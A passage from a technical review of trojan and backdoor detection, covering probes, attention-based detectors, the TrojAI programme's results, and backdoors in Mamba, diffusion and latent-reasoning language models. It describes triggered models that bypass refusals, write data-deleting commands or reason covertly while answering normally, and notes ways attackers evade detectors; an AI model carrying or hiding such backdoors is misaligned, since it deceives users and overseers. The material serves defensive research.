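Two CNN-era methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, check the training data by examining the network's activations. Both assume that a trojan's target class contains two kinds of example, which the network recognises for different reasons. For instance, the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker, but it recognises a real speed-limit sign by its number. The two kinds should therefore produce different activations in the last layers, even though the network puts them in the same class.

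Activation clustering takes the activations for all the examples in a class, divides them into two clusters, and checks whether one looks like a separate, usually smaller, group. Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which the activations vary most, on the theory that this direction separates poisoned from clean examples. If h is the list of activations for one example, m is the class average, and v is that direction, the example's score is

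score = ((h − m)·v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

Neither calculation depends on convolutions, since every neural network produces lists of activations. But the methods may not transfer, because both need the poisoned training data, which a customer who receives only a finished network doesn't have. Gao and colleagues rejected that requirement for the same reason. Both methods also examine one class at a time, but the training text of a language model has no classes.

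There also have to be enough poisoned examples to affect the statistics. Suppose they lie 10 units away from the clean ones in some direction, and clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the poisoned share is p, the gap adds p(1 − p) × 10² to the variance in that direction. If p is 10%, this adds 9, so the direction stands out. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the text. At that share the gap adds only 0.00016, which ordinary variation would hide.

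The principle could still hold in language models even if these two procedures can't exploit it. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that tests this more directly, using probes on 40 language models made for a TrojAI round. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. These probes used the difference between two averages:

d = (average activations when the trojan is active) − (average activations otherwise)

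The score for a new input is d·h, where h is the input's list of activations. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), d would be (2, 0). An input with activations (2.8, 5) would then score 5.6, and one with (1.2, −4) would score 2.4. The second activation doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second value.

The experimenters inserted each trigger at a random point in a text, cut off everything after it, and recorded the last token's activations after each of the model's 32 blocks. They counted the trojan as active if the text contained the trigger and the model wrote the target within the next 50 tokens. For comparison, they used clean texts, also cut off at a random point. In a second version, the clean texts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

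This control mattered in the earliest layers, where it reduced the probes' performance to chance. Without it, they did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything, presumably because they recognised the trigger's last word. With the control in place, scores rose quickly after the earliest layers and levelled off after about the fourth block. Reese and colleagues suggest that most of the trojan behaviour appears around that point. The result shows where a probe can first detect the trojan, but not which blocks produce the target text, because each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks receive, so information that appears early normally stays detectable.

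For each trojan, the experimenters then took the layer where the probe worked best. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. The scores fell into two groups that depended almost entirely on how the attacker had placed the target in the training examples:

| Position of the target in training | Average best ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
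| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

The length of the trigger, the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the number of training passes had little effect. One plausible explanation is that when the target comes immediately after the trigger, the activations at the last trigger token already encode the word the model will produce next. When the target can come later, those activations may contain less information about it.

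The labels may have contributed too. If a model recognised the trigger but didn't write the target within 50 tokens, the experimenters labelled the trojan inactive, so a probe that correctly detected the trigger would be scored as wrong. This probably wasn't the main cause, because trojans with higher attack success rates would then have been easier to probe, and among the trojans with scattered targets the correlation was slightly negative (−0.20).

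These results support the old assumption, since triggered inputs form a fairly separate group inside these language models. But the experimenters trained the probes on examples that contained the real trigger, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures have to find the group without labels. They also chose the best layer after seeing the test scores, which makes the results look slightly better than a defender could expect. The targets were fixed texts, which are simpler than the targets in the *Sleeper Agents* models. Researchers have also tried probes on those models.

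Sparse autoencoders could in theory find a trojan without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to an idea a person can name. If one corresponded to the trojan, a defender might find it by looking through the list.

Reese and colleagues tested two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully" and one clean. For each of the 12 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, some of which seemed to correspond to quantities, past times or music. They then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages that contained "playfully", the harmless word "talkative", or neither.

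If the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but comparisons between harmless passages showed the same difference, so the experimenters couldn't attribute it to the trojan. This is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the test covered one trojan in one model, and recording features only on neutral words could have missed a feature that is active on the trigger itself.

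### Triggers that capture attention

Detectors that use probes or damaged inputs closely resemble methods from CNN research. Defenders can also look for evidence in attention weights, which measure how much information each token takes from every other token.

Before comparing seven architectures, much of the same group had used this to locate triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used interpretation maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. For vision transformers, they multiplied the attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's score. For CNNs, they used Grad-CAM, which applies gradients to one of the last convolutional layers. They then covered the most important spot with a black square the size of the trigger and classified the image again.

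They planted the trojans with the hidden-trigger attack, so the trigger itself never appeared in the training data. To measure how well the black square covered the trigger, they divided the area the two shared by the total area the two covered together. If a 30-by-30-pixel square is shifted 10 pixels sideways from a trigger of the same size, the two share 600 of 1,200 pixels, for an overlap of 0.5.

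| Network | Overlap with trigger | Attack success before and after (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 0.19 | 55.0 → 49.0 | 71.6 → 59.0 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 0.07 | 41.8 → 42.6 | 66.7 → 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.04 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 73.9 → 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 → 16.4 | 79.0 → 76.9 |
| PatchConv (convolutions, then attention) | 0.27 | 38.4 → 14.4 | 80.3 → 76.0 |
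| CaiT (vision transformer) | 0.66 | 83.9 → 31.0 | 85.3 → 74.2 |

Blocking greatly weakened the attacks on networks with attention but made little difference to those on CNNs. It also often restored the right answer. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before blocking and 66% after. Clean accuracy fell slightly for ViT-Base and by 11 points for CaiT. The defence also doubles the running time because the network has to process each image twice.

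Subramanya and colleagues assumed the defender knows roughly how big the trigger is. When they varied the width of the black square from 10 to 70 pixels on ViT-Base, the defence worked best at 30 pixels, the trigger's true size, but almost every size was better than no defence.

They tried three interpretation methods on ResNet-18, and none helped, so they attribute the failure to the architecture rather than the method. This seems only partly justified. The ViT maps use attention weights, which CNNs don't have, so no test could apply exactly the same method to both. The type of attack may also matter. Februus, an earlier defence for CNNs, likewise finds and removes the suspected trigger, but it targets attacks that use visible patches during training. Maps may therefore locate triggers in CNNs that have learned from the trigger directly.

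Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, looked for a sign of trojans that would work for both images and text. Each block of a Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. In each head, every token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it takes information from. Lyu and colleagues count a head as captured by the trigger if

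(number of tokens that give their largest weight to the trigger) / (number of tokens) > α

where α is a threshold the defender chooses. With α = 0.6 and a sentence of 20 tokens, at least 13 would have to give their largest weight to the trigger. This also has to happen on enough different inputs.

The researchers trained 2,500 models, half of them trojaned. Some were versions of BERT that classified reviews as positive or negative, and the rest were ViTs that classified small images. To test whether captured attention heads contribute to the trojan, the researchers disabled those heads by setting the relevant weights to zero.

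| Models | Trojaned models with captured heads | Clean models with captured heads | Fall in attack success after disabling (points) | Fall in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 92% | 8% | 27 | 20 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 92% | 3% | 27 | 19 |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 75% | 10% | 28 | 22 |
| ViT, handwritten digits | 96% | 64% | 55 | 4 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 18% | 68 | 5 |

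Captured heads were much more common in trojaned models than in clean ones on every dataset, although 64% of the clean digit models also had some. In the ViTs, disabling these heads removed much of the trojan and left normal performance almost intact, which is good evidence that the trojan depends on them. The evidence for BERT is weaker, because disabling the heads harmed normal accuracy nearly as much as it harmed the trojan.

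Lyu and colleagues used this finding to build a detector that checks a model before use. It tries thousands of possible triggers (5,486 neutral words and some phrases for text, random 3-by-3-pixel patterns for images) and keeps those that send nearly all inputs to the same wrong class. It then flags the model if any of these triggers captures a head. This version needs no labelled models, and it was right 94% to 99% of the time on the five datasets. The methods they compared it with, mostly designed for CNNs or text, were right 43% to 71% of the time. Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing on the ViTs.

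Attention can't fully explain this accuracy. Using captured heads alone, the detector would have flagged about 64% of the clean digit models, yet it was right about 97% of the digit models overall. The first stage must therefore have excluded most of the clean ones. That stage was also easier because Lyu and colleagues apparently chose their text triggers from the same list of neutral words that the detector tries. An attacker who used a rare name or a long phrase might escape the first stage, and the detector would then never examine the attention.

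Several newer papers, including *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), claim that their attacks on vision transformers defeat some of the defences designed for that architecture.

In language models that write text, there is less evidence on attention, and it is less consistent. Reese and colleagues describe a trojaned Llama 2 model that refuses to help rob a bank unless the request contains the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". When the trigger was present, later tokens, including those in the model's answer, gave it a large share of their attention. However, this result comes from one prompt, and the share is large partly because it adds up the attention to the trigger's seven tokens. In a better-controlled test on Gemma 2, two trojaned models with different triggers each gave more attention to their own trigger than a clean model or the other trojaned model did, though the test used only five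 prompts per trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on nearly the opposite pattern, in which the tokens of a question take in little information from the trigger. The two findings may be compatible, because the trigger could strongly affect the model's answer but have little effect on the question's other tokens. But a detector that looks for most tokens attending to the trigger, as they do in BERT and ViTs, could then miss trojans in these models.

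## How far a finished detector works without retuning

A defender who downloads a trojan detector would like to run it on networks its makers never saw, without changing its settings or alarm threshold. Most published scores don't show whether that works, because researchers usually train or tune a detector on networks much like the ones they test it on. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. An IARPA fact sheet (2024) describes testing detectors in many domains "to explore solution generalization".

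### Secret networks and a public leaderboard

The agency announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the repair of trojaned networks. In each round, the organisers trained a set of networks for one kind of task and planted trojans in about half. They published some as practice material and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran these on the secret networks, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams did not receive the secret networks because people could have examined them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce detectors that work automatically.

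The organisers made 19,264 networks in all. The rounds listed below show how the tasks changed and how few networks the organisers could make once the networks became large.

| Round | Task | Practice networks | Secret networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 200 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classification | 1,656 | 1,008 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 288 |
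| December 2022 | PDF malware detection | 120 | 240 |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 476 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 |
| October 2024 | Large language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 |

The three sets of large language models, including the one for the repair contest, contain 194 models. These make up 1% of TrojAI's networks but take up a quarter of its 3.3 terabytes.

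The official results included only detectors that could also retrain themselves on a new population of similar networks. The organisers thus expected detectors to need retraining when the networks changed, and most leaderboard scores give little indication of how well a detector would work without it.

A network that makes many mistakes or is easy to fool with adversarial examples can look trojaned. To reduce such false alarms, the organisers also made the networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Teams still had to filter out many false alarms, and a defender checking ordinary networks, which lack this preparation, would presumably see more.

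### Old detectors on newer networks

The most direct test of a finished detector used three image-classification rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. TrojAI's evaluators ran the detectors submitted to each round on the networks from the other two.

No team's detectors carried over well to a later round. The Purdue team's August detectors did well on the August networks, but their success carried over only slightly to the December networks and hardly at all to the February ones. Its December detectors also failed on the February networks. The December detectors from a team at Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December networks but failed on the February ones. SRI's detectors kept slightly more of their accuracy in later rounds.

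Detectors worked better on older kinds of network than on newer ones. Some of the Purdue team's February detectors also did well on the August networks and passably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, because the detectors had become less specialised. By then, however, the team had already worked on the older kinds of network. One detector can apparently cover several kinds that its makers know about, but a defender facing a new kind needs a detector that works on networks its makers had not seen.

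The networks and their trojans varied in these tests, but the task stayed the same. Each detector was built for one task and one type of data, so the evaluators could run it only on rounds that shared both. They also tried to run older detectors on the image classifiers from September 2022, but the detectors couldn't load these newer networks because PyTorch, the software library they relied on, had since changed.

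The forward failures may look worse than they were because the evaluators scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln p averaged over the networks, where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and teams had to score below roughly half of that to beat a round. Giving a clean network a 99.9% chance of having a trojan scores 6.9, while giving it a 90% chance scores 2.3. A few overconfident mistakes can therefore raise the average sharply even if the detector still ranks most trojaned networks above most clean ones.

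Teams worked hard to adjust their probabilities to lower their cross-entropy. In the PDF malware round, one team submitted a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round (0.147) and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's detectors output a full range of probabilities and ranked the networks better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but its cross-entropy was 0.244. Probabilities adjusted this closely to one round could easily be wrong for the next. The cross-round scores don't show whether a detector had lost the ability to rank networks or only needed a new threshold.

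The evaluators also looked for overfitting within the February 2021 round. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the practice networks and poorly on the secret ones. The team's next submission did worse on the practice networks but well enough on the secret ones to beat the round. Teams might have learned about the secret test set by submitting repeatedly, so NIST held back a second secret set. Detectors did about equally well on both secret sets. The leaderboard therefore seems to be a fair guide to how a detector performs on new networks, provided they are made in the same way as the old ones.

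### When good detectors go wrong

After each round, according to IARPA, the evaluators tried to find out under what conditions the detectors work. They generally analyzed only detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. For each one, they trained a decision tree, which checks a series of a network's properties (such as how many classes it has or how long it was trained) to predict whether the detector will classify it correctly. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the prediction.

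Architecture often made little difference to detection accuracy. In the February 2021 round, architecture shifted accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on average, and the source of the background images shifted it by 0.9 points. The number of passes through the training data had a larger effect, at more than 4 points, as did the share of training images with a trigger, at 8.4 points. In the object-detection round of August 2022, the evaluators found that architecture had no appreciable effect on 70 detectors from ten teams.

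Other properties had much larger effects. The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Round | First group / second group | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Under 4 training passes / 4 or more | 94 / 75 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Higher learning rate / lower | 85 / 68 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | No trigger that changes an object's label / such a trigger | 89 / 67 |
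| Recognising names, May 2021 | All other networks / one type of word trigger | 90 / 47 |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | All other networks / one type of phrase trigger | 86 / 32 |

The detectors in the last two rows were good overall, but on networks with one type of trigger they were wrong more often than right. A defender who saw only the overall score wouldn't know about this weakness, and an attacker who found it could use that type of trigger every time.

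The findings on training settings are less consistent. More training passes made networks harder to judge in August 2022, but fewer passes did so in February 2021. A lower learning rate caused more errors in August 2022, while a higher one caused slightly more in the image-classification round a month later. In May 2021, neither setting had a noticeable effect.

Training may not be the cause of some of these effects. In a sentiment round, the detectors judged 92% of clean networks correctly but only 85% of trojaned ones, so any property that is more common in trojaned networks will seem to make detection harder. In February 2021, the number of training passes depended on how quickly each network learned and was not set by the organisers. If planting a trojan changes how quickly a network learns, the number of passes may partly reflect whether the network has a trojan.

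The margins of error are also too small. Reese and colleagues give margins of about one percentage point for the August 2022 comparison of training passes. But they treat the verdicts of 70 detectors on the same 144 networks as about 10,000 independent observations, although detectors from one team are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If all 70 had made exactly the same mistakes, the margin on the difference between 94% and 75% would be about 11 points. That 19-point difference would still exceed the margin, but the 3-point effect of learning rate that the evaluators report for September 2022 might be due to chance.

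The evaluators acknowledge that they had few networks relative to the number of properties that varied. The settings in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different networks, and they analysed around 300. They couldn't easily make more, because training even an image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on an expensive graphics processor.

A separate analysis suggested that hardening networks against adversarial examples affected the best detectors in February and April 2021, but the decision trees showed no such effect in April. The two analyses used different detectors, and one included only trojaned networks, so they may not conflict. Still, they show how much the answer can depend on the method when the sample is this small.

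### Why architecture seems not to matter

TrojAI's overall conclusion that methods often fail in a new domain without substantial work does not contradict the finding that a change of architecture hardly affects some detectors. The conclusion concerns a move to a new round or task, whereas the architecture results compare networks within one round, where the teams could practise on networks made in much the same way as the secret ones.

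Linear weight analysis uses a separate classifier for each architecture, so it can be equally accurate on all of them even if no classifier transfers from one to another. Its developers retune the method before evaluators compare architectures.

The evaluators' selection also favored the detectors most likely to look robust. They left out detectors that didn't reach a ROC-AUC of 0.85, and a detector that failed on a third of the architectures in a round would struggle to reach that. They also skipped rounds in which too few detectors worked.

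Even among these, there were exceptions. In September 2022, a team from Indiana University and the contractor Peraton judged 95% of ResNets correctly, but only 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets. ICSI's detectors scored 88%, 83% and 77% on the same three architectures. MobileNets are CNNs, like ResNets, so the lower accuracy wasn't limited to Transformers. A year later, in a question-answering round where all the models were Transformers, detectors judged 94% of MobileBERT models correctly, but 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. Reese and colleagues limit their claim of robustness to "well-known model architectures" and add that teams did not perform well on newer ones.

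It makes sense that differences in training and triggers still cause detectors trouble within a round. The learning rate affects how far the weights move while the network learns the trojan, and the trigger determines what a search has to find. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in both. Practice networks help only if they include enough examples of each combination of properties, and a few hundred networks are too few to do that for dozens of properties.

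TrojAI's two detection rounds for large language models show how much detection can depend on the type of trojan, even when the general kind of system stays the same. In the first round, the trojans paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. The models had seen these texts so often that they tended to complete them. For example, given "mercury", a model would continue with the rest of the trigger, "laboratory thermometer". The best detectors scored a perfect 1.0. The second round used trojans without a fixed response, such as the one that drifts into an advertisement, and the submitted detectors had ROC-AUC scores below 0.6. Their cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than answering 50% for every model. The rounds also differed in other ways, and teams had very few practice models for either, but the most likely cause of the drop is the lack of a fixed response, which BAIT, for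 instance, depends on.

### Retraining a detector has risks too

If a finished detector doesn't carry over, the defender can retrain it, provided suitable networks are available, but then has to choose the training settings again. To test how much this choice matters, the evaluators took a successful ICSI detector, with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, and changed one of its six settings at a time. They tried 128 values for each setting, retrained the detector each time, and recorded its outputs on 119 networks.

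About 1% of verdicts were wrong when either of two settings was varied across its whole range of values, compared with 10% for the detector's learning rate and 21% for the number of features that each of its decision trees could use. The learning rate had no clearly safe range, since the values that produced right and wrong verdicts largely overlapped. A defender with labelled networks could try several values and keep the best one, but a defender without them would have to guess.

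The evaluators did the same with a detector from the Purdue team and concluded that none of its five settings behaved well. Their own figures are more reassuring for two of the settings, suggesting that these had no effect on the detector's mistakes. Each produced 1,024 wrong verdicts, which is exactly 8 × 128, so the detector probably misjudged the same eight networks whatever the setting's value.

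### Detectors that covered more ground

The best example of a finished detector working in new settings comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. Reese and colleagues report a detector with a ROC-AUC of 99% in the environments it was developed for and 98% in new ones, without tuning.

TrojAI's agents were simple. In one task, an agent has to cross a grid through the only safe square in a line of lava. It receives numbers that describe the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The trigger rescales those numbers, and a trojaned agent has learned to walk into the lava when it receives the rescaled values. Detection was easier here than in many other domains, and several teams scored above 0.97 in a later version of this task. A new environment can also leave an agent's architecture and the general nature of its trojan unchanged. The drop of one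 point is impressive for a detector that nobody adjusted, but the change was much milder than a move from images to text.

TABDet is a single detector trained jointly on models for three language tasks. The January 2022 round offers some support for this approach, because it included models for several language tasks and the evaluators found that the task made no appreciable difference to the 25 detectors they studied. So a single detector can serve several tasks if its developers include them all in training. To find out whether it has learned something more general, they would have to test it on a task left out of training.

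The least encouraging case involves weaker trojans, which produce the target less reliably. Some of the top detectors for language models had scored 1.0 in the official test, but on 12 models with weaker trojans, the worst result was about the same as guessing. An attacker may not need a trojan to work every time, and could use a weaker one to improve the chance of avoiding detection.

Twelve models are too few to measure either success or failure precisely. Suppose that six are trojaned and six are clean. A detector that scores models at random has a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so the detectors that scored 1.0 were almost certainly better than chance. But a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would also get a perfect score in about one test in five, if its suspicion scores follow bell curves. Random scoring would give a ROC-AUC between about 0.16 and 0.84 in 95% of such tests, so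 a score of 0.5 is compatible with a detector that still works moderately well. The 0.5 is also the lowest of several results, and the lowest result from several small tests will often look bad by chance.

### Systems outside the programme

TrojAI's models had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Its text triggers were always particular words or phrases. It never tested a trigger that runs through the whole prompt, such as a writing style, which would be the textual equivalent of a colour filter.

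The programme also ended before the arrival of open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and of language-model agents that can use tools and act over many steps. The agents it tested were small networks that moved around simulated worlds. TrojAI therefore provides no evidence about whether a finished detector would work on reasoning models or tool-using agents, with or without retuning.

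## What would survive a change beyond the Transformer

When the field moved from CNNs to Transformers, attention replaced convolutional filters, but much of deep learning stayed the same. Developers still train networks by gradient descent. The layers are still differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to a weight or an input would alter the output. The network still forms internal representations, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training.

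Arguably, then, deep learning is a robust paradigm, and trojan research that relies only on these features should also outlast the Transformer. The evidence so far gives this some support. Data poisoning needs little more than gradient descent, and it has worked on every architecture discussed so far. Probes need only internal representations, and they separated triggered from clean inputs in language models. Methods with more specific requirements, such as last-layer features that are never negative, had more trouble.

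But these features guarantee only that a method can run on a new system. Neural Cleanse needs gradients and a list of classes, which vision transformers have, and it still did badly on several of them. The argument also rests on a single change of architecture. Woodside and Hendrycks trace a longer history, from decision trees and support vector machines through random forests to CNNs and vision transformers, to show that models have become steadily more opaque. A decision tree has no gradients or learned representations, so someone who had developed trojan detectors for decision trees would have had to start almost from scratch when neural networks took over.

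Researchers have already built several alternatives to the standard Transformer, which allow a partial test of the argument.

### The recurrent network experiment

Attention is expensive on long texts, because every token takes in information from all the earlier ones and doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A recurrent network instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. Mamba, the best-known of the recent designs called state-space models, works this way. If the state were a single number, each token would update it like this:

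new state = a × old state + b × input

In Mamba, a and b depend on the input. Suppose the old state is 10 and the input is 2. If a = 0.9 and b = 1, the new state is 11, which preserves most of the old state. If a = 0 and b = 1, the new state is 2, which preserves none of it. Hybrid models combine layers like these with attention layers.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applies three techniques from Transformer research to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Its closest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a Transformer with 3 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

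One of their tests resembles trojan detection. They fine-tuned each model on eleven tasks, such as judging sums or the sentiment of a text, to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In trojan terms, "Bob" is the trigger and the false answer is the target. They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations, using only easy questions with "Alice", and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

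Six kinds of probe had ROC-AUC scores between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the Transformer. (The summary table gives one Transformer score as 0.52, but that probe's results on the separate tasks average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably a mistake.) The probe that used the difference between two averages had the highest score on both architectures. Scores depended far more on the task than on the architecture. On sentiment, the best probe scored 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on the Transformer. On modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, it scored 0.49 and 0.55, about the same as guessing.

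Paulo and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of the false behaviour. It collects the probe's outputs from every layer into a list x and calculates how far that list lies from the usual ones:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average list for easy "Alice" questions, and Σ records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. With a single layer, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the output averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 0.5 is 3 standard deviations away. The detector had to tell hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones. Its best score was 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on the Transformer. With the same kind of probe, Mamba scored higher than the Transformer on four tasks and lower on seven. The detector had only seen prompts with "Alice", so it may have been reacting partly to an unfamiliar name rather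 than to the falsehood.

The other two techniques, steering and the tuned lens, also worked. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had little effect on some behaviours in each model. The tuned lens reads the model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers. Paulo and colleagues expected it to transfer because it relies on each layer adding its output to a running total, as layers in modern recurrent networks also do.

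That reason is narrower than the general argument about deep learning. A successor could keep gradient descent and differentiable layers but drop the running total, and then the lens might stop working. The experiment was also a mild test of transfer, because both models predict the next word in text, are about the same size, and differ mainly in how they pass information between tokens. Paulo and colleagues did not test weight analysis, trigger inversion or tools that trace individual circuits. Still, the experiment is the best available evidence on whether methods that only read or adjust activations would transfer, and it is encouraging.

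Woodside and Hendrycks's two comparisons with other safety research are less so. They said feature visualisation gives worse results on vision transformers. This method adjusts an image until it activates one channel of a network as strongly as possible, to see what that channel responds to. A probe can work without channels because it learns which combination of activations to read.

Their other comparison was between adversarial examples in images and in text, two areas that share little knowledge. They say that gradient attacks on images are very strong, while attacks on text are weaker and often don't use gradients. Both comparisons are brief remarks from 2022, made without data. Trojan researchers have since brought gradient searches to text by using mixtures of words, though this took considerable work. The comparison of images and text still suggests that a new type of data can be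 a bigger obstacle than a new way of passing information between tokens. Paulo and colleagues tested only the latter.

### Trojans in Mamba-type models

Attackers can plant trojans in state-space models too. *BadViM* (Wu, 2025) trojans Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images, by training the model so that its hidden states for triggered images resemble those for the target class. Wu reports that the trojan resists PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, the defences that Doan and colleagues built for vision transformers (ViTs). A defence that relies on how a ViT copes with missing patches would probably struggle on a different architecture. But Wu also designed the attack to be strong, so the architecture may not be the only reason the defences failed.

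*BadScan* (2024) describes a trojan in VMamba, another state-space model for images. The attacker builds the trojan into the architecture rather than the weights, so retraining shouldn't remove it and a detector that examines only the weights would miss it. Weight analysis has this gap for other architectures too, since an attacker who can alter a model's code could presumably try the same with a Transformer. The gap matters more for new architectures, because fewer people know what their code should look like.

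Recurrence also brings weaknesses that nobody planted. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) shows that certain inputs can overwrite Mamba's state, after which the model has trouble retrieving what it read earlier. Some of these inputs require neither optimisation nor access to the model's internals. The tests included Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid model. A trojan detector that searches for short strings with a drastic effect on almost any prompt might find one of these inputs in a clean model and raise a false alarm.

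### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a fully blank answer, predicts all the blanks at once, fills in some of them, and repeats until none are left. Developers have built such models with up to 100 billion parameters.

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had hardly studied trojans in these models. Trojans nevertheless work in them. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 40 trojaned diffusion models, and every trojan had an attack success rate of at least 87%. In one of the models, adding the word "Please" to a request for code can make the model write a command that deletes sensitive data. The attacks also exploit something specific to diffusion by interfering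 with the masking process during training.

Older detectors did not perform well. The researchers adapted seven, including STRIP, which distorts an input and checks whether the prediction stays certain. STRIP's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.25 to 0.55, at best slightly better than guessing. A simple check for words to which the model assigns low probability in context scored much higher, from 0.82 to 0.98. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, the strongest of the seven detected only 54.8% of triggered inputs on average.

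Their own detector, UNMASK, caught 99.3%, with ROC-AUC scores from 0.98 to 1.00. It uses the model's ability to fill in a blank anywhere, including in the user's prompt. For each token in the prompt, UNMASK calculates

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

Influence measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the token is blanked out. The model gives the token probability c when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m when the whole prompt is blank. If the context makes the token more likely, c exceeds m and the fraction is small.

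Suppose a question about how to bake a cake contains the stray word "sudo". The model might give "cake" a probability of 0.001 without context and 0.2 with it, so the fraction is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005. For "sudo", the probabilities might be 0.001 without context and 0.0001 with it, which makes the fraction 0.91. If blanking out either word changes the answer by 3 units, "cake" scores 0.015 and "sudo" scores 2.7. The two words would score equally on influence alone, which did no better than guessing in one of the experiments.

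UNMASK needs no clean reference model, only a set of clean prompts to fix the threshold. It uses a single prediction step, so it takes much less time than writing a full answer. After finding the trigger, the researchers trained each model to answer prompts with the trigger as it had answered them without it. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to clean prompts barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. An attacker could train the trojan to have less influence on the first predictions, but this cut its success rate from 82% to 6% in a test of only one kind of trojan in one model.

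STRIP and UNMASK both rely on the trigger outweighing the rest of the input. That principle survived the move to diffusion, but STRIP's procedure did not. Diffusion may not be the cause, because STRIP was made for classifiers and might have done just as badly on an ordinary text-generating language model. The comparison also comes from the developers of UNMASK, the rival detector. UNMASK does show that a new architecture can help defenders, because it relies on the model filling in an earlier word from the words on both sides of it, which most language models can't do.

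### Reasoning in hidden states

Reasoning models usually write their intermediate steps in words. Some experimental models instead feed their activations back in as the next input, so that a step of reasoning is a list of numbers. This saves time, but nobody can read the reasoning.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) planted a trojan in such a model to see whether probes could still detect it. The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and 12,000 stories about moral choices. One trigger "arms" the model, so that it reasons towards an immoral action but still gives a moral answer. A second trigger makes the model give the immoral answer, but only if it is armed.

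| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training examples | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming trigger | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Releasing trigger | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

An armed model therefore gives almost the same answers as a normal one. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the releasing trigger, where the answers differ. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither, where the answers are nearly the same. The ROC-AUC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first hidden step to 0.651 at the sixth.

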